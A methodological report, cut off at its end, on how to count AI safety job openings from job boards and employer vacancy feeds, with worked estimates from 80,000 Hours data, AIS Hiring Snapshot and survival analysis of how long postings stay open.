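# Estimating the number and mix of AI safety job openings, 2019 to 2026

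## What counts as an AI safety job opening

AI safety is the field of research, engineering and policy work that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Its employers are small nonprofits, companies that build AI models (such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), government bodies and universities. Jobseekers, funders and training programmes want to know how many positions these employers are trying to fill, and for what kind of work. No statistical office publishes these figures. The US government's monthly survey of vacancies sorts employers by industry and has no category for AI safety, so it counts an opening for a safety researcher at a software firm under software. Anyone who wants an estimate has to build one from job boards, employers' careers pages and lists of organizations.

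Counts of AI safety job openings can differ widely depending on what they include. In late May 2026, AI Safety Careers, a job board with a wide scope, showed 504 active roles. Three weeks later, AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69, using data taken directly from the hiring software of eight organizations. The gap is too large to be a three-week change in the job market. Before collecting any postings, the two projects had set different rules for which work, positions and employers to count.

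### Openings, postings and listings

An opening is a paid position that an employer is trying to fill from outside, whether or not the employer advertises it. A posting is a public advertisement for one or more openings, and a listing is a posting's entry on a job board. If a research institute wants two software engineers and advertises both jobs in one notice on three job boards, there are two openings, one posting and three listings. A hire is a person newly added to the payroll. Full-time equivalents (FTE) count one person's full-time work as one and part-time work as a fraction. If the institute hires one engineer full-time and another for three days a week, it has made two hires and grown by 1.6 FTE.

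The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey*, the US vacancy survey, counts a job opening when three conditions are met: a specific position exists and there is work for it, the job could start within 30 days, and the employer is actively recruiting from outside the establishment. Recruiting by word of mouth is enough, so an opening doesn't have to be advertised. The survey excludes positions open only to internal transfers and those that an outside contractor or consultant will fill. The European definition, in Eurostat's *Job vacancy rate (JVR)* (2021), is looser about time. It covers paid posts that the employer is taking active steps to fill from outside, either immediately or "within a specific period of time".

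The 30-day condition matters more for AI safety jobs than for restaurant jobs. A university that advertises in March for a researcher to start in September has a vacancy under the European definition but not the American one. Academic posts and fellowships often have lead times that long, so the European definition fits the field better.

Neither definition mentions listings, and for good reason. Employers put the same position on several platforms and sometimes leave the advertisement up after filling it, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics points out in explaining why its survey asks employers directly. Boards also copy from one another. *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*, a site for jobs and courses at charities and similar organizations, takes most of its entries from two other boards, so adding its total to theirs counts many postings twice. The error can run the other way too,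 since the institute's single notice hides a second engineer. Lightcast's *What's the Difference Between Job Postings and Job Openings?*, a help page from a company that supplies labour-market data, puts it bluntly: "one posting rarely equals one job opportunity". (Lightcast itself uses "openings" for something else again, an estimate of job growth plus the need to replace workers who retire or leave an occupation. Figures under the same name are not always the same quantity.)

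### Stock and flow

A stock is the number of postings or openings live on a given day. A flow is the number of new ones in a given period, such as a month. In the American survey, openings are a stock, counted on the last business day of the month, and hires are a flow, made up of all additions to the payroll during the month.

If hiring is steady, a simple identity connects the two:

stock = flow × average time open

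If 100 new jobs are advertised each month and each stays open for two months on average, the number open on any day (the stock) is about 200, and the number advertised over the year (the flow) is 1,200. If employers then take three months to fill a post instead of two, the stock rises to 300 without any extra jobs, and someone comparing two snapshots of a job board would report 50% growth. The flow can also mislead, because a post that goes unfilled and is advertised again can be counted twice.

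People who ask how many AI safety jobs there are may instead mean all the jobs that exist, most of which are already filled. Eurostat's vacancy rate divides vacancies by the sum of vacancies and occupied posts. If the research institute has 18 staff and two openings, its vacancy rate is 10%. If it opens eight positions over the year, a headline could report its number of jobs as 20 (all posts), 2 (openings today) or 8 (openings this year).

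### Which work is AI safety

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This broad definition includes work on algorithmic bias, misinformation and privacy. They acknowledge that people in the field often use the term more narrowly, for catastrophic risks from future systems, such as AI that enables large-scale terrorism or pursues its own goals at odds with human welfare. They think the narrow usage is a mistake, partly because the two kinds of work are continuous and partly because efforts to reduce harm should compete on their merits rather than on which side of an arbitrary line they fall.

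They may be right, but their argument is about what the field should be. A person counting jobs needs a definition that two readers would apply in the same way to the same advertisements, and the wide definition is hard to use that way. Compliance officers at any bank that uses AI reduce some harm from it, so they might count. The definition also covers only research projects, which leaves it unclear whether to count an accountant at a safety institute. Narrow definitions can be hard to apply too, because an advertisement for a red-teamer (someone who attacks a model to find its failures) may not specify whether those failures are catastrophic or merely embarrassing. Some definitions are also narrow in an unhelpful way. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote one from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, that describes AI safety as "an area of machine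 learning research", which, taken literally, excludes every policy job in the field.

In practice the disputes are about three groups of jobs around a core that everyone includes:

- Information security at AI companies. A security engineer who protects a trained model from theft is doing ordinary security work, but a stolen model may escape its developer's safeguards. 80,000 Hours, the careers nonprofit that runs the best-known board, includes such roles.
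- Responsible AI, which covers fairness, compliance and the internal rules that companies set for their own use of AI. A count restricted to catastrophic risk drops nearly all of it.
- General AI policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, has advertised for a policy analyst to work on economics, labour and education. Whether that is a safety job depends entirely on the definition.

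The board with 504 roles lists jobs from all three groups, as well as technical roles at leading AI companies. Its statement of scope includes the caveat that "Not every role is a pure AI safety role". Even its narrower category, AI Safety Careers' *AI Safety Jobs*, with 237 roles, has included a Bosch engineering job on sensors for self-driving cars and an xAI job building infrastructure for reinforcement learning. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish the concept people think they are applying from the one that governs what they do in particular cases. A job board's published criteria are evidence of the first and its listings are evidence of the second, so anyone who relies on a board should read a sample of its listings.

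The range of jobs a board lists can also change. In July 2026, 80,000 Hours announced in *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) that its board had stopped posting mid-career and senior roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change. This adds no AI safety jobs by itself, but it raises AI's share of the board, so a chart of that share would show an increase that employers did not cause.

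### Which positions are jobs

Job boards list other opportunities as well as jobs. *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* lists the MATS Program, which trains AI safety researchers, as a 12-week fellowship with a stipend of $1,250 a week plus housing and meals. The fellowship is paid and open to outsiders, and its length alone does not rule it out, since the American survey counts short-term and seasonal positions. But a fellow works less than a quarter of a full-time year and will probably be looking for another position soon afterwards. If MATS takes 100 fellows, it adds 100 openings to the count but only about 23 full-time equivalents to the field's labour for the year.

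Whether a PhD place counts as a job opening can depend on the country. German universities commonly employ doctoral researchers on a salary, while American universities mostly admit them as students and pay a stipend. A rule based on employment contracts will therefore include the AI safety PhD place that the University of Stuttgart has advertised, but may exclude an American place for the same research. Paid internships are easier to classify because they meet both official definitions.

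Other entries are not jobs under any reasonable definition. A call for proposals offers a grant to whoever writes the best application, and may not involve a post. Volunteer posts are unpaid. General expressions of interest, which organizations use to collect names for future vacancies, don't meet the American survey's first condition, that a specific position exists. AI Safety Careers has also listed a six-day course on hardware in Cambridge.

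A workable rule is to count salaried posts, permanent or fixed-term, and to report fellowships, internships and PhD places separately. Counting them all together without saying so distorts comparisons over time the most, because a new training scheme can look like a hiring boom. It also gives a misleading picture of a beginner's chances, because a dozen fellowships are very different from a dozen permanent jobs.

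### Which employers count

Two methods are in use, and many counts mix them. One is to choose organizations and count every job they advertise. The other is to count only the safety roles among each employer's vacancies.

Counting every opening at an organization works for nonprofits that do only AI safety work, but not for AI companies, most of whose staff build and sell products. AIS Hiring Snapshot therefore shows Anthropic only as a comparison and leaves it out of the total of 69. 80,000 Hours selects individual roles instead. On 11 November 2026 it showed 39 open safety, policy and security roles at Anthropic, 28 at Google DeepMind and 28 at OpenAI. Those 95 roles outnumber all the roles the snapshot found at its eight organizations in June. The two figures can't be added together because their dates and methods differ, but a count that leaves out the AI companies misses a large part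 of the hiring.

Mixing the methods affects the measured balance between kinds of work. An office manager at a safety nonprofit counts because every job there counts, but one at Anthropic does not, even though its safety teams also need office support. This counting rule is part of the reason operations jobs will appear concentrated at nonprofits.

Even deciding what counts as a "dedicated organization" takes some judgement. The snapshot's *Coverage roster* (2026) includes the UK government's AI safety institute, with 6 roles, and Goodfire, a start-up that studies the internal workings of AI models, with 24. Someone who thinks a venture-backed company doesn't belong among mission-driven organizations would exclude Goodfire, which would cut the total from 69 to 45. Governments and universities raise the opposite problem, since a very large employer may have only one AI safety post. The US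 government's entry on the 80,000 Hours board had 15 open roles in November, but it covers biosecurity and nuclear security as well as AI, so at most 15 were AI jobs.

### Role families and sources

Openings fall into four role families, based on the kind of work. Research covers people who produce new findings, such as a research scientist who designs experiments on how models behave. Engineering covers people who build and run the systems, such as the infrastructure engineer that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, sought to manage its cloud computing. Policy includes analysts who draft proposals for legislators. Operations covers people who keep an organization running, and a typical post is a coordinator who manages a shared workspace and its events. Many jobs fit two families, and job boards often give them two labels.

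The evidence comes from four kinds of source. Curated job boards cover many employers, but their staff choose which jobs to list. 80,000 Hours describes its board as a list of "publicly advertised vacancies" that it finds promising, and warns that roles outside the US and UK may be underrepresented. Employer feeds are machine-readable vacancy lists that an employer's own hiring software publishes. They don't depend on a curator's choices, but they miss every employer without such software. Field maps list the organizations working on AI safety, often with founding dates and staff estimates, so they describe filled jobs better than open ones. Surveys of employers can cover hiring that nobody advertises, but they are usually small. The forum page *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* summarizes one that drew on 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads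 and funders.

### A template for stating a count

Other people can use a count if they know which work, positions, employers, places and dates it covers, and whether it is a stock or a flow. One sentence can include all of this: "On [date], or between [dates], [employers] in [places] had [number] live, or new, [openings, postings or listings] for [positions] in [work]." For the snapshot, using details from its *Method & limitations* (2026), the sentence would be: "On 17 June 2026, eight AI safety organizations with machine-readable vacancy feeds, one of them a government body and none of them a leading AI company, had 69 live postings, in any country, for positions of every type they advertised, in any line of work." This is a stock of postings, so any posting for two engineers counted once.

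## Counting from the 80,000 Hours job board

The 80,000 Hours job board has some figures for almost every year from 2019 to 2026, so it is the obvious place to look for a trend. It covers many causes besides AI, including global health, biosecurity and animal welfare. Because staff choose the listings, a rise can mean that employers advertised more jobs, that staff looked in more places, or that staff became less selective.

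### How a vacancy reaches the board

Staff regularly check the vacancy pages of a list of organizations and take suggestions from experts, colleagues and the public. They post each vacancy that they judge could help someone work on one of the problems that 80,000 Hours considers most pressing, or build the skills and contacts to do so later. According to 80,000 Hours, judging a vacancy normally takes less than a minute when the organization and the type of role are familiar. Reviewers spend longer on unfamiliar ones and sometimes consult outside experts.

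In 2019, 80,000 Hours staff reviewed about 20,000 vacancies and posted about 1,000 on the job board. At a minute each, the reviewing alone would take about 330 hours, or about eight working weeks. *Open position*, the organisation's 2022 advertisement for someone to run the board, mentions vacancies from hundreds of sources and an outsourced team that helps gather them.

Because the reviewers accepted only 5% of vacancies, the total is very sensitive to their standards. If they had accepted 6%, the board would have posted 1,200 jobs in 2019, a fifth more than it did, with no change in hiring.

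80,000 Hours warns that the board may underrepresent new organizations it hasn't heard of and large ones with too many vacancies to search through. Both gaps affect the count of AI safety jobs. A new nonprofit may fill its first few posts before 80,000 Hours hears of it. If staff start checking the nonprofit's vacancy page a year later, the count will show a burst of hiring in the wrong year.

### Recovering past listings

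The board shows what is open now. Anyone who wants earlier figures has to piece them together, and every method loses something.

80,000 Hours also publishes its listings as a spreadsheet, which has had columns for the publication date, closing date and main problem area, so a copy can give a monthly count of AI roles. But the copy will lack any roles that staff had already removed, and older months will have lost more of their roles. A single copy can therefore make hiring seem to rise steeply even if it has been flat. Downloading the spreadsheet every week and keeping all the copies solves this, but only from the first download onwards.

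Asking the board for its data gives access to older postings. In 2026 Conor Barnes, the board's manager, gave an outside analyst its records of postings in AI safety and security from 13 March 2023 to 9 March 2026. The file contains 3,654 postings from 540 organizations. Each posting has one or more skill tags, which the analyst used to find out which skills employers wanted. To compare types of employer, the analyst sorted postings by simple rules, such as counting any organization with "university" in its name as academia. These rules classified only 1,700 postings, so the comparisons leave out more than half of the data. The analyst kept general expressions of interest and possible volunteer posts, believing there were few.

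The board's records can also be broken down by experience level. In a forum discussion about whether biosecurity employers mostly want experienced people, Barnes, in *All of Conor Barnes 🔶's Comments + Replies*, did this for the biosecurity roles the board posted in 2025, using categories that add up to 287 roles. Someone at 80,000 Hours could presumably do the same for AI in earlier years. However, outsiders see only the jobs that staff accepted, with the labels staff gave them, and can't tell how many similar jobs staff turned down.

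Old emails are another source. Govindan (2020), in *Fwd*, forwarded an 80,000 Hours job alert from 7 August 2020 to an online discussion group. The alert announced 160 new vacancies since the previous email and 523 in total, but it described only 15 jobs, so we can't tell from it how many of the 160 were in AI.

A collection of such emails can form a time series. Wen (2024), in *An Analysis of Engineering Jobs on the 80,000 Hours Job Board*, took the board's totals from the regular updates and the engineering jobs from a separate set of alerts. Wen, who worked for a group that helps engineers find socially useful careers, had kept the alerts for 15 months but may have deleted some. Most of the jobs had closed by the time Wen analysed them, so Wen had to guess many locations and engineering specialisms from job titles and employers' websites.

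Web archives such as the Wayback Machine save pages at irregular intervals. If the board loads its listings after the page opens, the archive may save the page without them. Even a complete copy shows only the jobs listed at that moment, so jobs that opened and closed between two copies are missed. If every listing stayed up for nine weeks, close to the 2024 average, and the archive saved the board every 13 weeks, nearly a third of the listings would not appear in any copy.

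### The total for all causes

The board's first surge came mostly from a redesign rather than from employers. The redesign, in 2018, increased the number of vacancies from about 20 to more than 100, according to 80,000 Hours' *list of 80 000 hours content from the last 4 months summary*. In December 2018, 80,000 Hours' *Find your highest impact role* reported 169 live vacancies, with 77 added in the past month. Two months later, *Find your highest impact role* (2019) reported 235, with 104 added in a month.

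Annual totals for 2020 to 2024 come from 80,000 Hours' review of 2023 to mid-2025. The table combines these totals with the approximate figure for 2019 and the AI counts, which begin in 2023.

| Period | Listings published, all causes | Average per week | AI listings per month | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 1,000 | 19 | no count | – |
| 2020 | 1,820 | 35 | no count | – |
| 2021 | 3,212 | 62 | no count | – |
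| 2022 | 4,317 | 83 | no count | – |
| 2023 | 5,210 | 100 | 63 | 14.5% |
| 2024 | 5,498 | 106 | 105 | 23% |
| January 2025 to 9 March 2026 | no count | – | 115 to 125 (inferred) | – |

The total tripled between 2020 and 2024, but annual growth slowed from 76% in 2021 to 34%, 21% and then 6%. Much of the rise probably came from 80,000 Hours putting more work into the board, since the number of jobs worth listing is unlikely to have tripled in four years. In the 2022 advertisement, the organization said that it wanted to increase its investment considerably and might hire more people for the team. In a later article on its AI listings, it acknowledged that it had "gotten better at adding more jobs over the years".

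The annual series stops in 2024. The text of 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, which covers the second half of 2025, reports on people who found jobs through the board but gives no total for vacancies. *Organisational reviews*, the 80,000 Hours index of such reports, lists nothing more recent. The review published in mid-2025 puts the board's listings at about 5,000 roles a year, a figure too rounded to show whether listings rose or fell from 2024 to 2025.

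Wen's figures can be used to check these totals, but only after correcting for how often the update emails were sent. Between May 2022 and February 2024, most of the emails announced 80 to 110 new jobs. Wen calls them "fortnightly (now weekly!)" without saying when they changed. Fortnightly emails would have announced 2,080 to 2,860 jobs a year, around half the published totals. Weekly emails would have announced 4,160 to 5,720, a range that includes the totals for both 2022 and 2023. The emails must therefore have been weekly for most of the period, and probably all of it, since the advertisement of early 2022 already refers to "weekly email updates".

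In six LinkedIn updates from 2024, 80,000 Hours announced between 59 and 157 new roles "since last week", an average of 101. At that rate, the board would add about 5,200 roles a year, which is within 5% of the published total.

The frequency of the emails also affects estimates of how long jobs stay open, which divide the number of live vacancies by the rate at which new ones are listed. The six LinkedIn posts show an average of 887 live vacancies, so a listing lasted about nine weeks. The figures for February 2019 imply about ten. The middle of Wen's range of 680 to 880 live vacancies implies about eight weeks if the emails were weekly but 16 if they were fortnightly, so mistaking weekly emails for fortnightly ones would make employers appear to take twice as long to fill their posts.

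The annual totals show that the rate of new jobs rose by about a fifth, from 83 a week in 2022 to 100 in 2023. Wen describes the rate as consistent over the period, and a chart of the emails could easily look flat because both numbers are between 80 and 110.

### The AI listings

80,000 Hours posted an average of 63 AI-related roles a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024, an increase of 67%, according to its 2025 newsletter article *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*. The number rose throughout 2023, levelled off in 2024 and reached a record in January 2025. The increase in the average therefore comes mostly from growth during 2023, after which postings stayed near their new level throughout 2024.

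Multiplying the averages by 12 gives 756 AI listings in 2023 and 1,260 in 2024. AI's share of all listings on the board rose from about 14.5% to 23%. AI listings grew by 504 while the whole board grew by only 288, so listings for other causes must have fallen by 216, or about 5%. This shift could reflect what employers were advertising. It could also have happened because the board's team had limited time and gave more of it to AI.

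No one appears to have published a count of the AI listings for 2025, but subtracting the 2023 and 2024 postings from the file of 3,654 gives an estimate.

The file starts on 13 March 2023, so it covers 9.6 months of that year. At 63 postings a month, those months account for about 605. Subtracting these and the 1,260 postings from 2024 from the file's total leaves 1,789 for the 14.3 months from January 2025 to 9 March 2026, or 125 a month. But postings were rising in 2023, so the later months of that year must have had more than an even share. In the most extreme case, all 756 postings from 2023 came after 13 March, which would leave 1,638 for January 2025 onward, or 115 a month. The true figure should be between 115 and 125 a month, which is 10% to 19% above the 2024 average.

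This works only if the newsletter and the file define AI roles in the same way, and they may not. The newsletter counted roles that may help to reduce risks from AI, while the file covers "AI safety and security". The board's spreadsheet lists a main problem area for each job and sometimes secondary ones, so one count might include a biosecurity job with a secondary AI label while the other leaves it out.

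Even a small difference between the file's definition and the newsletter's would change the estimate substantially. If the file's definition covers 10% more jobs, the estimate on the newsletter's definition falls to between 91 and 102 a month, below the 2024 average. If it covers 10% fewer, the estimate rises to between 143 and 153. The calculation makes another jump like the one in 2023 unlikely, but it can't establish that there was any growth.

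There appears to be no published count of the board's AI jobs for the years before 2023. The summary of the 2021–2022 review by 80,000 Hours reports that clicks on vacancies tripled between 2020 and 2022, but clicks don't measure how many jobs were listed. Of the 30 jobs highlighted in the board's announcements from December 2018 and February 2019, seven were at AI organizations, including DeepMind, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety nonprofit. Staff evidently chose the highlights to show the variety of causes, so they are a poor guide to the other listings.

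If AI had made up 14.5% of the board in 2022, as it did in 2023, there would have been about 52 AI listings a month. This is a rough ceiling, because AI listings were still rising during 2023, so the 2022 share was probably lower. The board was changing too quickly to extend the guess back to 2019.

There also seems to be no published count of new AI listings since 9 March 2026. The November figures cover only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and they give the number of jobs open at one time, so they can't extend a series of new listings per month.

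### Trends that come from the board's own choices

The clearest example of a trend created by the board itself comes from outside AI. Until October 2022, its "engineering" tag covered both software and physical engineering, such as mechanical and chemical work. 80,000 Hours then separated the two after Wen's group raised the issue. The board posted fewer than five physical engineering jobs a month at first, then around ten a month from July 2023.

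80,000 Hours explained the increase in engineering alerts when it reviewed a draft. Its staff had made a push to find technical biosecurity roles in June and July 2023, and every engineering alert that Wen had from those two months was for a biosecurity job. Wen had also considered three other explanations. The board might have been adding more jobs of every kind, but its overall rate had hardly changed. Wen might have deleted the earlier alerts, but was 85% sure of not having done so systematically. A sudden rise in the number of useful engineering jobs seemed very unlikely, because many of the employers had existed for years.

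Elsewhere in the same analysis, Wen takes the rise as evidence that demand for engineers has grown. Employers may well have wanted more engineers, but given the staff's explanation, the alerts would have shown the same rise even if they hadn't.

A single search by the staff could more easily double a category of five jobs a month than one of 63, so it is unlikely to explain the whole rise in AI listings. But a jump in one kind of AI job may reflect what the staff were looking for at the time.

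80,000 Hours has become stricter about which OpenAI jobs it lists. It used to list some non-safety roles at leading AI companies because it thought they were good places to gain experience and connections. Its highlights for February 2019 included a recruiter and events specialist at OpenAI and a research software engineer at DeepMind. In 2024, after several safety researchers had left OpenAI and the company's restrictive exit agreements had become public, the board started listing only information security and direct safety roles there. Barnes wrote that it was leaving out some of OpenAI's "safety-ish" roles because staff weren't confident that they were really about safety. He has since described a general policy of not listing jobs that advance AI capabilities at the leading companies.

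The 2025 newsletter article reports fewer safety-relevant postings at OpenAI over the previous year and more at Google DeepMind. OpenAI may have cut back its safety hiring, but the board's stricter rule would produce the same fall even if OpenAI's vacancies hadn't changed. The rule also makes it harder to extend the AI series back to 2019, because the early years would include jobs that the board might now reject.

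The mix of employers has a similar problem. Nonprofits posted the most AI roles in 2023 and 2024, except for a brief period in early 2024 when companies and government bodies overtook them. 80,000 Hours notes that this may be because it is a nonprofit that works closely with other nonprofits, and that it may be missing good jobs elsewhere.

In early 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some of the changes that followed, such as labels highlighting important AI roles, affected only what visitors noticed, but others affected which jobs the board listed. According to 80,000 Hours, staff would spend somewhat less time on global health, climate change and animal welfare. They would still list jobs in those areas but would rely more on other organizations' evaluations, and they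 accepted that they might miss less established employers.

This change falls within the period for which the subtraction gives 115 to 125 AI listings a month. If staff used the time they saved to look for AI jobs, their extra searching could account for some or all of the apparent growth since 2024. The tighter rule on OpenAI has the opposite effect, lowering the 2025 count relative to 2024, because it applied to all of 2025 but only part of 2024. The size of each effect is unknown, so it is unclear whether employers advertised more AI safety jobs in 2025 than in 2024.

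The effect of automation is harder to assess. Over the two years to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours more than halved the staff time needed to run the board, partly by automating the work. Software that checks vacancy pages more often could catch postings that a person would have missed, and quicker reviewing leaves time to watch more employers. Either would raise the count even if hiring didn't change. The total grew by only 6% in 2024, so automation can't have had a large effect that year, but there is no 2025 total to check for a later effect.

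The July 2026 rule against mid-career and senior roles in some areas outside AI causes another break in the data. 80,000 Hours said at the time that it would slightly widen its criteria for early-career roles in the same areas, which would make up for some of the loss. The total may therefore fall less than it would from the rule alone, while the listings outside AI become more junior. In a comparison of the experience employers ask for before and after that July, AI jobs would become more senior relative to the rest of the board even if no AI employer had changed its requirements.

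## Collecting postings directly from employers

Many organizations run their careers pages on hiring software from companies such as Greenhouse, Lever or Ashby, and employer feeds come from that software. An analyst who collects postings from these feeds no longer relies on a job board's reviewers, but still has to choose which employers to include.

### Building the record

Collecting postings directly starts with a list of employers. AIS Hiring Snapshot considered 13 organizations and publishes the status of each, so readers can see which ones are missing. The 80,000 Hours records for 2023 to 2026 include 540 organizations, so the list could be much longer.

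The next step is to find each employer's feed. The feed's address usually contains a short name that also appears in the address of the careers page. Greenhouse requires a key to submit applications but not to read vacancies.

The analyst then has to save every feed daily, because a posting disappears from the feed once the employer takes it down. Greenhouse's *Job Board API* and Ashby's *Job Postings API*, the two companies' technical guides, describe feeds of currently published jobs only. For each posting, the analyst records the first and last day it appeared and keeps the entry after the posting closes. These dates are enough to work out the stock, the flow and how long each posting stayed open.

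The dates an analyst records when collecting postings are more reliable than the dates employers' postings carry. Ashby gives the date when the employer last published a posting, so a job that has been up for six months can look a day old after the employer republishes it. The sample entries in Greenhouse's guide include the date of the latest update but not the date of publication.

If a download fails or an employer switches software providers, all the employer's postings seem to close at once. Logging failed downloads, and waiting until a posting has been missing for several days before marking it closed, should prevent most of these errors.

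The main drawback is that the record starts only when someone begins saving the feeds, so feeds saved from December 2026 onwards will contain nothing about hiring in 2019.

### Employers without a feed

Four of the 13 organizations on AIS Hiring Snapshot's roster have no machine-readable feed: Redwood Research, GovAI, Apart Research and Palisade Research. They advertise through general-purpose tools such as Airtable and Notion. Excluding Anthropic, which the project uses only for comparison, the total omits a third of the employers. GovAI is the only one that the roster classifies as a governance organization, so the count probably misses policy jobs in particular.

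The project plans to add these employers' jobs by hand and to label every role with how it was collected. It had added none by 17 June 2026. A count based only on feeds will probably overrepresent larger employers, since a group of five people has little reason to buy hiring software.

Most government bodies are left out too. The UK's AI safety institute uses Greenhouse, but governments commonly advertise through central civil service sites. An analyst can collect American federal jobs from usajobs.gov, which the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* uses to identify federal postings in its workforce data. The roster includes no universities, which are harder to cover because their vacancies are scattered across separate recruitment sites.

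### One day at eight organizations

Of the 69 roles that AIS Hiring Snapshot found on 17 June 2026, 46% (about 32) had explicitly senior titles and 6% (about four) were open to early-career applicants.

The seniority classification depends mostly on words in the job title. "Senior", "lead", "manager" and "founding" mark a role as senior, while "intern", "fellow" and "junior" mark it as entry-level. A role also counts as open to early-career applicants if its description requires two years' experience or less. Only 11 descriptions gave a minimum number of years, and their median was four.

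The rules classify nearly half the roles as neither senior nor open to beginners. A posting for a "Research Engineer" that doesn't specify any years of experience falls into this group, even if the employer would hire a promising graduate. The 6% is therefore the share of roles clearly marked as accessible, and the share that beginners could get may be higher. AIS Hiring Snapshot also notes that employers often fill senior jobs without advertising them, so the data undercount senior demand, which pushes the accessible share up. The size of either error is unknown. Because only four roles were counted as accessible, two more internships would have raised the share to more than 8%.

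The project found a similar early-career share at Anthropic and suggests that the shortage is field-wide. That comparison is weak because most of Anthropic's vacancies have little to do with safety. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that sales and related work made up 31% of Anthropic's open roles in March 2026, while research made up only 12%.

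Denain and Hutcheson report that research made up 7% of OpenAI's listed roles and that its 21 chip-related jobs made up 3%. These figures imply a total of about 700 listed roles, including about 50 research roles of all kinds. Anyone who collects postings from a company like this has to pick out the safety jobs one by one, which requires much of the same judgement as curating a job board.

### How long postings stay open

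AI Evals Jobs, a board run by Will Hannay, collects job listings every day from 94 companies and keeps them after the jobs close. Hannay (2026) reported that 500 closed roles had stayed open for a median of 46 days. A quarter closed within 19 days, and a quarter stayed open for more than 110.

| Kind of work | Median days open |
|---|---|
| Post-training and reinforcement learning | 19 |
| Alignment and interpretability | 41 |
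| Evals and benchmarks | 47 |
| Red team and safeguards | 52 |
| Human data and annotation | 74 |

The board covers more than AI safety. It includes post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable product, and human data work, which supplies the examples and ratings for that training. Much of the work in both areas makes models more useful rather than safer. The three categories closest to safety have medians of 41 to 52 days, so the wider scope probably doesn't distort the overall median much.

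Hannay has a commercial interest in the board, which is meant to make money by charging employers to feature listings. The data are free, and Hannay published the method and asked readers to look for errors. The post's advice that checking weekly for post-training jobs is too slow suits a board that updates every morning, but someone who checks weekly will find a posting that stays open for 19 days with at least 12 days left to apply.

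Hannay treats a role as closed when it leaves the employer's feed. This usually means the employer filled the role, but the employer may instead have withdrawn it or moved its careers site. The figures exclude roles open for more than two years and roles with a closing date earlier than their posting date. If every posting date were the date the board first saw the role, no role could close before it was posted, so at least some posting dates must come from employers. If those include Ashby's dates, republished jobs will seem to have been open for less time than they were.

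### From time open to the number of live jobs

We can use these durations to estimate how many jobs are open at once, because the average number open equals the rate of new postings multiplied by the mean time a posting stays open (Little's law).

The 80,000 Hours board added 105 AI postings a month in 2024. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, the analysis of the board's records, gives an average of 102 a month over three years, so the choice of period makes little difference. If each posting stays up for 46 days, about 160 are live at once (105 postings × 46 days ÷ 30.4 days in an average month).

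But the 46 days is a median, and the rule needs a mean, because jobs that stay open longer add more to the stock. If five jobs stay open for 10, 20, 46, 110 and 300 days, the median is 46, but the 300-day job raises the mean to 97. Hannay's figures are skewed in the same way. A lognormal curve, a common model for durations with a long tail, fits the median and both quartiles almost exactly and gives a mean of about 107 days. Cutting the curve off at two years, as Hannay's exclusion rule does, lowers the mean to about 87. Using these means raises the estimate from 160 live postings to roughly 300 to 370.

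The curve's long tail is a guess, so a check that doesn't depend on it is useful. In 2024, listings of all kinds on the 80,000 Hours board lasted about nine weeks on average, which would give about 220 live AI postings. This is probably the best of the three estimates because it uses a mean from the same board, although AI jobs may stay open for more or less time than other jobs. The original estimate of 160 is probably too low.

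### Postings that have not closed yet

Another reason to expect the median of 46 days to be too short is that it covers only closed postings, and slow ones are more likely to still be open. For example, a board that has been running for 60 days can't have recorded both the opening and closing of a posting that lasted 100 days. When Hannay published the figures, the board had 623 open roles and 500 closed ones, so the median left out more than half of the roles.

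If a posting is still live after 80 days, we know only that it will last at least that long. Statisticians call this right-censoring. *A Wave of Resignations in the Aftermath of Remote Onboarding* (2025), a study of when employees quit a company, includes only a minimum time before resignation for people who still worked there when the study ended.

A survival curve uses this partial information. It estimates the share of postings that are still open after any given number of days. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, takes each day on which something closes and calculates the share of postings that stay up, counting only those that the analyst has followed for that long. It then multiplies these shares together:

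S(t) = product, over all days r up to t, of (1 − d_r / n_r)

Here d_r is the number of postings that close when they are r days old, and n_r is the number still open and under observation just before that age.

Suppose a new board has seen ten postings. Two closed after 10 days, two after 20 and one after 40. Of the five still open, two went up 15 days ago, one 30 days ago and two 60 days ago.

| Age in days | Open and under observation | Closed at that age | Share that stayed up | Estimated share still open |
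|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 | 80% |
| 20 | 6 | 2 | 4/6 | 53% |
| 40 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 36% |

The number under observation falls from eight to six between days 10 and 20 because two of the postings are only 15 days old. They count towards the estimate for the first 15 days and then drop out. The five closed postings were open for a median of 20 days. The curve first falls below 50% at day 40, so the estimated median for all ten is 40 days.

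The mean is the area under the curve. In this example, the area up to day 60 is about 36 days, compared with a mean of 20 days for the closed postings. The true mean is higher by an unknown amount, because two postings were still open after 60 days. A board needs to run for longer than most of its postings stay open before it can supply a reliable mean for the stock-flow rule.

The method assumes that postings still open when the data end would later close at the same rate as other postings of the same age. *Short-term rental market occupancy* (2026), which applies survival curves to holiday lets, states the condition as censoring that "carries no additional information" about when the event will happen. A job board can easily violate this assumption. If Hannay had recently added several companies that recruit for human data, where postings stay up longest, the newest postings would close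 more slowly than the older ones, and a single curve for all of them would be misleading. A separate curve for each kind of work would help.

Postings already up on the board's first day also need care, because others from the same period had closed before tracking began. The resignations study avoided this problem by including only people who joined after its records began, and a board can do the same with postings. If Hannay included older postings with the employers' dates, some long-running jobs would appear among the 500, and the median would be less biased. But the post describes the 500 as roles that "opened and closed on the board", which suggests that older postings were left out.

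### Whether quick closure means an inside candidate

Hannay infers from the 19-day median for post-training jobs that employers fill most of them with candidates they already know, and that the posting is close to a formality. If so, a count of postings would overstate the number of jobs that are really open to outsiders.

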